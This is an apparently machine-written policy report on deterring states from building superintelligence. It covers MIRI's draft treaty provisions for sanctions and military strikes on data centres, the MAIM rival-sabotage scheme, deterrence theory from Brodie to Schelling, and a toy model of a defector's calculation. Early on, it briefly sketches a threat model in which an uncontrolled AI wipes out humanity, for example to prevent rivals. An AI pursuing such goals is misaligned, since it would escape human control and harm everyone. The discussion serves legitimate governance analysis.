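# Deterring a State from Building Superintelligence: The Logic of a Great-Power Threat of Pre-emptive Action

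## What would the coalition declare, and what would it threaten?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build ASI, and some writers on AI risk think states should ban it until researchers know how to build it safely. But a state might refuse to comply with a ban. One proposed remedy is for the great powers to declare jointly that they will treat anyone's attempt to build ASI as a threat to their own survival, and that they will use force to stop it if nothing else works. The declaration is meant to deter such attempts so that the great powers never have to use force.

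As far as the public record shows, no governments have issued such a declaration, so the evidence on how one might work is indirect. It comes from draft treaty texts, deterrence theory developed for other weapons, and the history of threats and strikes against nuclear programmes.

The plainest version of the idea comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. On a page titled *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all sincerely believe that their survival depends on nobody building a superintelligence. These leaders make it unmistakably clear that they will treat any attempt as a threat to their lives and are ready to respond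 in self-defence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a leader who considered the danger imaginary "probably wouldn’t want to try their luck against that coalition".

Yudkowsky and Soares think most governments would not need to be threatened, because a government that understood the danger would already fear ASI. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world, has not fired them at anyone. They suspect that people who expect some country to cheat are picturing a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but grant that some government might believe them and gamble. The declaration is meant to deter that government with the threat of military attack, which even a sceptic about AI would have to take seriously.

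*If Anyone Builds It* also warns that the coalition should announce plainly, well in advance, that it would use force, because the most likely way it would end up using force is that some government guesses it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares have limited military action in mind, but they accept war if the other side chooses to escalate.

In this report, the coalition is the states that make the declaration and commit to enforcing it. A defector is any state that builds ASI, or prepares to, in defiance of the declaration, whether or not it has signed any agreement.

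### Why a foreign data centre would count as a threat

Self-defence is usually a response to an attack. To extend it to a data centre in another country, the proposals need the premise that ASI built anywhere endangers everyone. The technical case for this premise appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's Technical Governance Team that contains the fullest treaty draft of this kind. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to explain why the system did one thing and not another, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. A system that outclassed people at everything and pursued goals of its own might wipe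 out humanity deliberately, for instance to keep people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of doing something else. If that is right, the danger hardly depends on which country builds the system.

The same premise explains why the threat has to cover countries that never joined the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

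Many people reject the premise or accept only a weaker form of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ and that many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI can outperform humans at all tasks; the majority gave a lower figure. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) was the magazine article that put the threat before a wide public. One commenter responding to it on the discussion site LessWrong put the risk at about 1 per cent. He feared the restrictions more, because he thought they would delay medical advances and risk technological stagnation. He described this view as common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

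Scher and colleagues answer that a 10 per cent risk is already enough, because no government tolerates odds like that from a nuclear power station. That is a fair argument for wanting a ban, but it fits poorly with the supplement, where a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is the estimate that might tempt a reckless state to go ahead. Around the odds that many experts give, then, a coalition has good reason to be frightened, but a reckless state may still have reason to proceed. The threat would be almost redundant if every government believed extinction was nearly certain. It matters when governments disagree about the danger, but that disagreement also makes the coalition harder to assemble.

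### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence means keeping a state from taking an action by threatening to punish the state or to make the action fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on a rival proposal, gives the example of Taiwan: the United States tries to dissuade China from invading through the prospect of military intervention and severe economic damage. In the case of ASI, the coalition has deterred a government that drops its plan for a secret data centre because it expects to lose the building.

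Compellence is making a state stop or undo something it has already begun. If the chips in that data centre are already running, a demand that the government switch them off is compellence. Deterrence and compellence are harder to separate in practice, because companies already say they are working towards ASI. A declaration issued now would deter some governments and would have to compel others, including the two most important members of the coalition.

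A state can be threatened with denial, meaning that its forbidden project will fail, or with punishment, meaning that it will suffer in some other way. Bombing the data centre is denial, while an embargo that impoverishes the country but leaves the data centre running is punishment. MIRI's example of denial is arming an ally so that an invasion would fail, and its example of punishment is threatening an aggressor with sanctions that would leave it worse off even if the invasion succeeded.

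The red line is the announced act that triggers the response. In the Taiwan case, it is the start of a large-scale attack. In the draft agreement, it includes a training run above a fixed amount of computation. A threat is credible if the defector believes the coalition is able and willing to carry it out. A threat to bomb is not credible to a government that expects the bombers to get through but does not expect any president to send them.

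A threat also needs assurance, which is the promise that a state that complies will be safe from attack and from being overtaken. The state has to believe this promise as well as the threat, or it has no reason to comply. A country that surrenders its AI chips, for example, wants to know that its neighbour has surrendered the same kind of chips and that nobody will bomb it anyway.

Breakout time is how long a state would take to complete the forbidden system after deciding to break the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft keeps this time fairly short because it allows existing AI chips to remain under supervision. If the world scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give everyone else far longer to intervene.

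The proposals themselves blur the last distinction, between pre-emption and prevention. Pre-emption stops an attack that is about to happen, for example by striking missiles as their crews fuel them for launch. Prevention removes a more distant danger, as when Israeli jets destroyed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Scher and colleagues write that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI", and they describe ASI as a threat that demands pre-emptive action. In the usual sense of the words, nearly all of this is prevention. Under the draft, the defector's work on ASI must be imminent, but the harm could be years away. Nobody could say how many, since the draft rests on the admission that no one can predict when further progress would produce a dangerous system.

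Its defenders reply that ASI, unlike a missile, may offer no visible last safe moment at which to act. AI systems that do AI research could take a project from human level to far beyond it in months, and a mistake at that stage might leave nobody to correct it. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on stopping the work before anyone has trained a dangerous system. This is a serious reason to think that prevention may be the only defence available, but it would still be prevention rather than pre-emption, because a coalition that struck early would be acting on a forecast. It would have to persuade other governments and its own voters to trust that forecast.

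### What the draft agreement would allow

A declaration a few sentences long leaves open who decides that an attempt is under way, what to hit, and when to stop. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft covers these questions under the name "Protective Actions", meaning measures, up to military force, that stop ASI development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, has almost the same article, and its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Both versions come from the same circle at MIRI, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

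At the start of the article, the parties recognise that ASI developed anywhere on earth would threaten all of them, and they invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter (whether the Charter extends that far is a separate question). By signing, a state concedes in advance the point it would most want to dispute if it later became the target.

The trigger is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing or deploying ASI, or imminently intends to, in breach of the agreement's rules on training, chips or research. This applies whether or not the state is a party to the agreement. Proving that somebody is aiming at superintelligence would be hard, since a large training run looks much the same whatever its purpose. *If Anyone Builds It* gets around this in Article II of its version, which requires everyone to presume that AI development aims at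 ASI if it breaks the training limits and lacks authorisation. A government that trained an oversized medical model without permission would therefore be treated as building superintelligence. This presumption makes the red line much easier to apply, but it also means that the coalition could threaten war over a project whose builders never intended to create superintelligence.

Under Article XII, any single party may act on the evidence without a prior vote. Article XI offers a slower process, in which one state raises a concern and the other must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The agreement's Executive Council can then recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before striking, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary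 for its own security. The meaning of "credible" therefore matters a great deal, because the state that wants to strike may be the only one to judge the evidence before it does.

The parties are supposed to use force only after trying measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This requirement doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because the article already justifies early action by the speed of the threat, a government that wanted to act quickly could easily claim the exception.

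When the milder measures fail, the party may sabotage the project through cyber operations, intercept or seize clusters of AI chips, destroy AI hardware by military action, or physically disable the facilities the project depends on. The draft does not name researchers as targets, but it introduces the list with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. The party must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weak promise. The limits on its aims are firmer. It may not use the operation to take territory, change the regime or extract resources, and it may not occupy the country permanently.

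In the terms set out above, Article XII is a threat of denial, preceded by punishment. The sanctions hurt the defector in general, while force may be used only to make the project fail and must end when the project does. This fits a view that MIRI reports is common among deterrence theorists, that credible threats of denial are more stable and less likely to escalate than threats of punishment. The drawback is that denial deters only if the defector expects it to work. A defector who expected to lose one data centre and finish the project in another would have little to fear.

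Several of the remaining paragraphs offer the defector assurance. At the start of an action, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish a statement that explains its protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is attacking, and commits it to stopping once specified conditions are met. It must then stop immediately if the coalition certifies that the work has ended, if the defector verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or if the acting state itself concludes that the danger has passed. These terms are meant to let the defector end the attack through its own actions, because a government that believed the bombing would continue whatever it did would have a strong reason to rush the project to completion.

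The parties also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This does little to restrain a defector, because a state outside the agreement has promised nothing and a party that defects has already broken the treaty. But the promise could plausibly keep other powers out of the fight. If the United States struck a data centre in a country friendly to China, China would already have agreed not to call it aggression, and its restraint might matter more than anything the defector did.

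Finally, the Executive Council reviews each action after the event. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to other violations, with extra monitoring, a demand that the offender relinquish hardware, a call for sanctions, or even a recommendation of Protective Actions against the state that misused them. How much this would restrain anyone depends on who sits on the Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, it begins with only the United States and China, so the United States would hold half the seats in a review of its own strike. In the supplement's version, it has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council, and most decisions need only a majority. That Council would be more independent, but the great powers would probably be slower to accept it.

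Scher and colleagues cite precedents for these measures, including the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states take such measures, but in none of these cases did great powers jointly announce in a treaty beforehand that they would.

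Arms-control agreements usually leave the possibility of force unspoken. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs could do the same, but they give two reasons for being explicit. The first is that deterrence is central to whether the agreement works, and a threat works better when everyone can see the incentives. The second is that stating the power to use force lets the agreement limit it, through the public statement, the stopping conditions and the review. They particularly want to reach governments that wrongly see a recklessly built ASI as a benefit. Fear of the technology will not restrain these governments, so they need to see that force is possible as a last resort.

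### Leaving the agreement

A threat against defectors would have little effect if a state could escape it by leaving the agreement first. Most arms-control treaties allow a state to withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and later withdrew to continue developing nuclear weapons.

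Article XV is meant to stop a state from escaping the agreement's restrictions by withdrawing. The agreement has no end date, and a party may withdraw, on twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those twelve months it must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves, including by handing over its chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disabling them. Nothing in Article XV limits Article XII, so a state that has left remains a target, like any other non-party, if credible evidence shows it is working towards ASI.

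In effect, a government can withdraw from the agreement's obligations but remains subject to the threat. Scher and colleagues say that requiring a state to disarm when it leaves goes beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a case of a state being held answerable after withdrawing from a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not make North Korea stop. The case is an adequate precedent for the principle, but it counts against the idea that the principle restrains states.

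The obvious weakness is that a state determined to race would not spend its last twelve months dismantling its own data centres. Its refusal would at least give the coalition up to a year's warning. Scher and colleagues also list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two great powers could build kill switches into each other's chip clusters, require new chips to get regular approval from several governments to keep running, or place the most important infrastructure in third countries where the others could seize it. Each measure would replace part of the threat with a physical ability to shut the project down, so less would depend on anyone's willingness to carry out the threat.

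### The 2023 article

Two years before the book, Yudkowsky brought the idea to the public in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors on which companies train AI, track every such processor sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some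 risk of such an exchange.

Readers disagreed over what he had proposed. One on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a plan to strike countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty" was not treaty enforcement. Another, commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on LessWrong, called it an attempt to establish unprecedented norms that would probably end in pre-emptive war if other nations disliked the terms. Defenders replied that the threat was conditional, that treaties with clear enforcement tend to reduce fighting, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first in practice. They added that a country that flouted the Biological Weapons Convention without having signed it could hardly expect to be left alone.

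The 2025 drafts address some of this criticism. They include sanctions before force, proportionality, the public statement and the later review, which are absent from the passages that caused the argument. These additions make the threat closer to a procedure than a simple willingness to bomb. The ranking of AI above nuclear war has softened too, and a note in If Anyone Builds It calls the creation of a single ASI by a non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". The central objection remains, because states that never consented are still targets. On the drafts' premise about the danger, no country can be exempt, since a superintelligence built there could end the world. Better drafting cannot settle whether such a strike is justified, because people disagree about the risk. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent will see a club of powerful states bombing a country for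 owning computers, while someone who accepts the premise will see self-defence.

### Rivals who threaten each other

A different scheme needs no club. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that deliberately echoes the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and with the right stabilising measures those threats could deter every state from starting one. The scheme responds to a broader fear than the declaration does, because it treats a rival with superintelligence as dangerous whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

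The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. In MIRI's summary, it starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on the hardware, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a small measure is enough. The upper rungs also move from denial to punishment, which Article XII tries to avoid by strictly limiting action to preventing ASI. MIRI's main complaint is about where MAIM draws its red line. MAIM forbids "destabilizing" projects without defining them exactly, and Hendrycks's example, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, comes very late in the process. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. The November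 2025 draft follows that advice by limiting chips and training.

Under MAIM, the United States and China threaten each other, and each develops AI as far as the other will tolerate. Neither has to sign anything or agree with the other about the danger. Under the declaration, they first commit to giving up ASI and opening their data centres to each other's inspectors, then jointly threaten any defector. This requires far more of them politically, but it lets the coalition truthfully tell a defector that it demands nothing its own members have not accepted. Members also agree from the start to inspections that show each of them whether the others are complying. MAIM's proposers want inspections too, but they expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage, so that nobody has to rely on espionage alone. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know whether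 its rival had crossed the red line, but could obtain them only through a threat that already depends on knowing this.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a coordinated halt with a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, which is similar to MAIM. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under the halt. Under sabotage, they rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as middling. They say sabotage needs little cooperation, while the halt would be difficult to implement. These ratings are the judgement of two MIRI researchers who openly favour the halt, and the ratings for the halt assume that it has been achieved.

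The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because Article XII applies to parties as well as outsiders. If American intelligence found a hidden Chinese training project, the United States could claim the right to sabotage or bomb it, and China could do the same to a hidden American one. The draft agreement therefore keeps MAIM's mutual threat between the two powers that matter most, and adds inspections that both have accepted by treaty, an earlier red line and a written promise not to retaliate.

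## When does a threat stop a state from acting?

Both the declaration and MAIM assume that a government will give up something it badly wants if other governments threaten it in the right way. The theory behind that assumption developed in response to the atomic bomb. Its early writers relied mostly on deduction and seldom tested their claims against history, so their work is a better guide to what makes a threat effective than to how often threats succeed. They also wanted to stop states from attacking one another, whereas the coalition wants to stop a state from building something inside its own borders.

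### From winning wars to averting them

In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) reasoned that an attacker who expected atomic retaliation could not gain from a war even by winning it, because the victor would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, including Germany. He concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

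He thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker, or even just the attacker's belief in one, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". The punishment was so terrible that even a modest chance of losing every large city should stop almost anyone. Article XII of the draft agreement limits the coalition to wrecking the project, which would hurt a defector far less. To be deterred, a defector would therefore have to think it much more likely that the threat would be carried out and its project would fail.

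Another passage in Brodie's essay is closer to the case of ASI. He considered what would happen if states agreed to suppress atomic bombs and one of them secretly built some anyway. He thought this would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable, and he noted that the state might have no aggressive plans. It might cheat because it feared that others were cheating and wanted to be on the safe side. More threats would do little to deter such a government, since fear is what made it cheat. Brodie insisted on safeguards that promised to be almost 100 per cent effective.

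In 1954 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles introduced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would not tell an enemy in advance when, where or how it would answer aggression. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, objected the same year that the threat was too large for the small wars Dulles hoped to prevent. The Soviet Union might know that the United States could destroy its cities but doubt that it would do so over a local conflict in Asia. After Kaufmann, strategists treated the credibility of a threat as a separate problem from the strength behind it.

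In *Deterrence and Defense*, Glenn Snyder (1961) connected deterrence with defense, which strategists had tended to treat separately. An army that can defeat an invasion may also discourage one, which is called deterrence by denial. Snyder had explained in a 1959 paper that denial tends to be more convincing than punishment, because an enemy can see troops and fortifications but has to guess whether the other side would carry out a reprisal.

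The coalition's version of denial mostly lacks this advantage. Nothing blocks the defector's project until the coalition decides to send bombers, so the defector has to guess at the coalition's intentions, just as it would with a threat of punishment. A kill switch already built into the chips, or a shortage of chips, would be much more like Snyder's troops on the border.

### Why a threat needs a promise

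In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a strategic move as one that changes another party's choice by changing its expectations of what you will do. Those expectations cover what you will do if it obeys as well as if it doesn't. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A sentry who threatens to shoot an intruder at the next step deters him only if the intruder believes he won't be shot if he stands still. Schelling once tried the vague threat of his own anger on one of his children, but it failed because, as another child pointed out, he was already angry.

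He thought writers on deterrence forgot about the promise because deterrence usually conveys it without anyone having to speak. As long as the intruder stands still, the sentry doesn't shoot, and the intruder can see that the promise is being kept. Compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act, is harder. If I park my car across your path, you decide whether there is a crash, and I can wait indefinitely. If I want you to move your car, I have to drive at you and set a deadline long enough for you to comply but short enough that you have to. "Do nothing" is a clear instruction, but if I tell you to go back, I also have to say how far. And if I tell you to retreat a mile, I can't easily show that I won't demand a second mile once you have gone.

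The coalition's promise to leave compliant states alone would therefore be easier for some countries to believe than for others. For a country with no advanced AI industry, each year without coalition action against it would confirm the promise. A country whose companies already run large training clusters would have to shut some of them down by a set date and surrender a set number of chips before it had seen any such proof.

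The threatened state would also have reason to expect further demands after it complied. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, which is why Yudkowsky proposed in a 2023 article that states keep lowering the limit on computing power. The coalition could announce at the start that the limit would fall, so that later cuts were part of the original bargain. But it could not publish a schedule, because nobody knows how fast the algorithms will improve.

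More recent scholars of coercion, including Reid Pauly, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, have studied the promise to spare a target that complies as a separate problem. A target may believe a threat completely and still resist because it expects to suffer even if it gives in. This problem would be acute for the coalition of six powers imagined in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Its strength would make most of its threats believable, but would also mean that nobody could make it keep a promise.

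### Seven conditions

MIRI's essay on MAIM turns the theory into a checklist. It draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, and it appeared in a series whose authors do not claim to speak for all of MIRI. Deterrence succeeds under these conditions:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
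2. The deterring side can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain from the unwanted action.
7. The state on the receiving end responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Perfect rationality is not on the list. The seventh condition asks only that a government take consequences into account when it decides.

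According to the essay, MAIM is unlikely to provide effective or stable deterrence. Its largest fault concerns the red line. AI systems speed up AI research a little more with each release, so a state could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. A project could also reach the forbidden ability without aiming for it. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, but cannot predict by how much. After training, developers can extend the model's abilities by giving it tools and software to work with.

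MAIM's threat also looks weak compared with what a state could gain by defying it. Its proposers describe the stakes as permanent dominance for the winner and subjugation or death for everyone else. The essay predicts that sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. A government with so much at stake might well accept a delay. To deter it, the threatening state would have to rely on the most severe steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, which carry a greater risk that the conflict would get out of control. The essay adds that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inferiority, so each has a standing motive to break out.

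Parts of this criticism also apply to the declaration. A bare promise to act against "any attempt" to build ASI is no clearer than MAIM's ban on destabilising projects. The draft agreement's limits on chips and training runs meet the first three conditions better, but the first holds only while building ASI takes more computing power than the limits allow.

The checklist's seven conditions also don't require that a state be safe if it complies. The essay mentions credible assurances only at the end, as a subject for further research, and mainly in connection with sharing AI's benefits. By Schelling's reasoning, a threat could meet all seven conditions and still fail because its target expected to be no better off for complying.

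### The defector's calculation

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show how these conditions interact. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build ASI. It would gain B from success and lose L if the ASI destroyed it, and it puts the chance of destruction at r. The coalition stops the project with probability p, which costs the government C. Not building is worth V. A government that cares only about the average outcome builds if

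(1 − p)[(1 − r)B − rL] − pC > V

The part in square brackets is the project's value if nobody interferes, and the rest accounts for the chance that somebody does. Every quantity is the defector's own estimate, so p is the chance of interception the defector expects, which may differ from what the coalition's generals know.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. Let B be 100, L be 1,000 and C be 50. The table shows how likely the government must think interception is for the coalition's threat to deter it. In the middle column, not building is worth 0 to the government. In the right-hand column it is worth −30, because the government suspects that a rival is building in secret.

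| Government's estimate of r | Interception needed if V = 0 | Interception needed if V = −30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 8% | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 10% | No threat needed | 0.50 |
| 12% | No threat needed | No threat needed |

Persuading a government that ASI is dangerous lowers the chance of interception needed to deter it. A government that thinks ASI is harmless gives up only if it expects the coalition to stop it at least two times in three. One that sees a 5 per cent chance of destruction gives up at a little under one in two, and one that sees a chance above about 9 per cent leaves ASI alone without any threat. If scientists raised a leader's estimate from 5 per cent to 8, the required chance of interception would fall by more than half.

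The 9 per cent figure assumes that destruction is ten times as bad as success is good. If nobody threatened them, a leader who weighed the two equally would go ahead at any risk below 50 per cent. So a government can accept the experts' estimate of the danger and still want to build superintelligence.

The more a state would lose if its project failed, the lower the chance of interception needed to deter it. At a risk of 5 per cent, raising C from 50 to 200 lowers the necessary chance from 0.47 to 0.18, which illustrates Brodie's argument. If the government lost nothing by failing, any chance of success would be worth taking, and only certain interception would deter it. Denial therefore works partly because failed projects are expensive. A state that could rebuild cheaply, or whose companies bore the losses, would be harder to deter.

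The right-hand column shows how much fear of a rival matters. At a 5 per cent risk, it raises the chance of interception needed to deter a government from 0.47 to 0.79. At 10 per cent, a government that would have left ASI alone now holds back only if it is threatened and expects to fail half the time. The −30 is not extreme, since a rival with a 60 per cent chance of finishing an ASI that had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would account for all of it (0.6 × 0.05 × 1,000), even without any fear of domination. At a 5 per cent risk, inspections that convinced the government no such rival existed would do as much good as raising the chance of interception by 32 percentage points.

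Fear of the coalition itself has the same effect. If the government expects an attack that inflicts a loss of 50 whether or not it builds, then V is −50, and even certain interception only makes it indifferent between building and not building. If it instead sees a 30 per cent chance of that attack despite complying, the probability of interception needed to deter it is 0.63 at a 5 per cent risk from ASI. Making the attack ten times as damaging lowers this to 0.36, but no increase in the damage can bring it below 0.3, because the threat gives the government a reason to comply only if building makes an attack more likely.

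This is why a coalition cannot simply make up for weak assurances with a stronger threat. The bombers and cyberweapons that raise p may also lead a nervous government to expect an attack even if it complies, which would cancel part of their deterrent effect.

Real governments care about risk, though the formula assumes they are indifferent to it. MIRI notes that states often avoid gambles, so a leadership that feared losing a huge investment or starting a war might hold back even when the average outcome favoured building. It also warns that uncertainty about AI could instead lead leaders to assume the worst about their rivals and take risks to escape a disaster they otherwise think inevitable.

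### When leaders misread the threat or cannot afford to heed it

In the 1970s and 1980s political scientists began comparing deterrence theory with historical cases, and several came to doubt the theory. Robert Jervis stressed that a threat works only through the target's perception of it, and that leaders misperceive threats in many ways. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 despite strong evidence that it would lose. A coalition could state a position it considered perfectly clear, and the other government could still mistake it for a bluff or the start of an attack.

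Richard Ned Lebow, who wrote several of the best-known critiques of deterrence theory with Janice Gross Stein, found that leaders who started crises usually felt cornered, and he doubted that they were mostly looking for an opportunity. They feared that the balance of power was about to turn against them, or they faced unrest at home, a weak hold on office, or rivals within the elite. An aggressive policy seemed the only way out, and they tended to discount warnings. Threats could make things worse by confirming their fear that time was running out.

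In the formula, these pressures lower V. Soviet leaders played down the dangers of invading Afghanistan in 1979 because they were preoccupied with the danger of losing a client state. A president might find giving up ASI almost as alarming as an airstrike if he had promised voters that their country would lead the world in AI and its stock market depended on that lead. The coalition could easily miss this, because it would be looking at the defector's air defences rather than its politics.

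There may also be no single decision to deter. Case studies of wars often can't pinpoint when a government chose to fight, because the conviction built up over months or years. A state could drift towards ASI in the same way, by approving one larger data centre after another. MIRI adds that private companies drive most AI development, and that a government might not interfere for fear of spoiling its chance of winning. Such a government would reach the red line without weighing p against C.

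Paul Huth's 1988 study of attempts to deter attacks on other countries gives some reason to doubt the more pessimistic conclusions. He found that short-term military and diplomatic moves did affect how crises ended, and that most challengers had strategic aims rather than domestic ones. Defenders did best when they were firm but willing to reciprocate, succeeding nearly 80 per cent of the time, while a past record of intransigence cut the success rate by a third. Huth's cases were military confrontations in which the challenger wanted something limited, so these percentages cannot be applied directly to ASI. His finding that it helps to pair threats with concessions is easier to apply, because a concession raises V. For example, the coalition could offer a share in the benefits of permitted AI, so that a leader who stopped would have something to show the public in return.

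The critics' work also suggests that timing matters. Patrick Morgan, another deterrence theorist, distinguished general deterrence, which keeps a state from seriously considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, which restrains a state that already wants to attack. General deterrence is much easier because the government has no urgent motive to attack and no preparations to abandon. A declaration would be most likely to work on governments that have not yet tied their security or prestige to building ASI, though some probably already have.

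### Actors that no threat can deter

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) imagines a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt about its safety to hesitate. Other states and large technology companies range from supporting a halt to openly opposing one. Some opponents believe ASI will bring them unlimited wealth and power, and want it whatever the risk. The essay argues that deterrence cannot solve the problem in that world, because enough powerful actors think they can win the race. It concludes that the states that want to survive have to make it impossible for anyone to build ASI by unsafe methods.

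This seems to conflict with the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, which predicts that even a leader who disagreed about the danger would not test the coalition. Both can be right, because they describe different people. The leader in the supplement thinks the danger is imaginary, but may have ordinary hopes for the technology. Suppose again that success is worth 100 to him, and that he could lose 500 by defying the great powers, because he might end up at war with them. A 17 per cent chance of interception is then enough to stop him, even though he sees no risk in ASI.

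The builder in *The Coalition* differs in how much he values success. If success is worth 10,000 to him and being stopped after defying the coalition is still a loss of 500, he builds unless he thinks the coalition is at least 95 per cent likely to stop him. If destruction by the technology is still a loss of 1,000, he would have to think it about 91 per cent likely before he gave up without being threatened. On these invented figures, the coalition can manage a builder who doubts the danger, but not one who places an enormous value on success.

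The coalition's declaration would discourage the least committed governments first, so those that went ahead anyway would tend to be the ones that most wanted ASI or were most confident of getting away with it. Even if the supplement's claim held for nearly every leader in the world, that might not be enough, because on MIRI's own premise a single exception could be fatal.

The practical difference between deterring such a builder and defeating him is smaller than *The Coalition* suggests. A coalition that could make ASI impossible to build would have pushed p close to 1, and most builders who could see this would not start. MIRI still lists inducements and the threat of enforcement among the ways to gain compliance. The difference is in how much the coalition can rely on the threat alone. A coalition that expects to deter may be tempted to announce the consequences and work out how to enforce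 them later, while one that expects to face an undeterrable builder needs the inspectors, the control over chips and the ability to strike before anyone tests it.

Brodie accepted that irresponsible or desperate men might again govern powerful states, and that some might be beyond persuading, but he thought it possible to convince at least their military supporters that aggression would bring substantial losses. An ASI project likewise needs engineers, ministers, suppliers and funders, and a leader with unlimited hopes may depend on many people with ordinary ones. The coalition would do well to address its threat, and its promise of safety, to them too.

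*The Coalition* weakens its own claim by saying in a footnote that undeterrable actors need not exist, because it is enough for worried states to fear that they might. That is a sensible reason to prepare for the worst, but it is also the reasoning of Brodie's frightened cheat. A government that could have accepted the declaration would see the coalition preparing to defeat an unidentified enemy, and would have to consider whether it was the intended target.

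## Why would a defecting state believe the threat?

The great powers have weapons that could hit a data centre, but a defector has reason to doubt that they would use them, because an attack might start a war that nobody in the coalition wants. Schelling noted that military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities rather than his intentions. Deterrence depends on intentions, however, and he thought a government's hardest task was to communicate its own. Some governments bluff, and others mean their threats but change their minds when the time comes to act.

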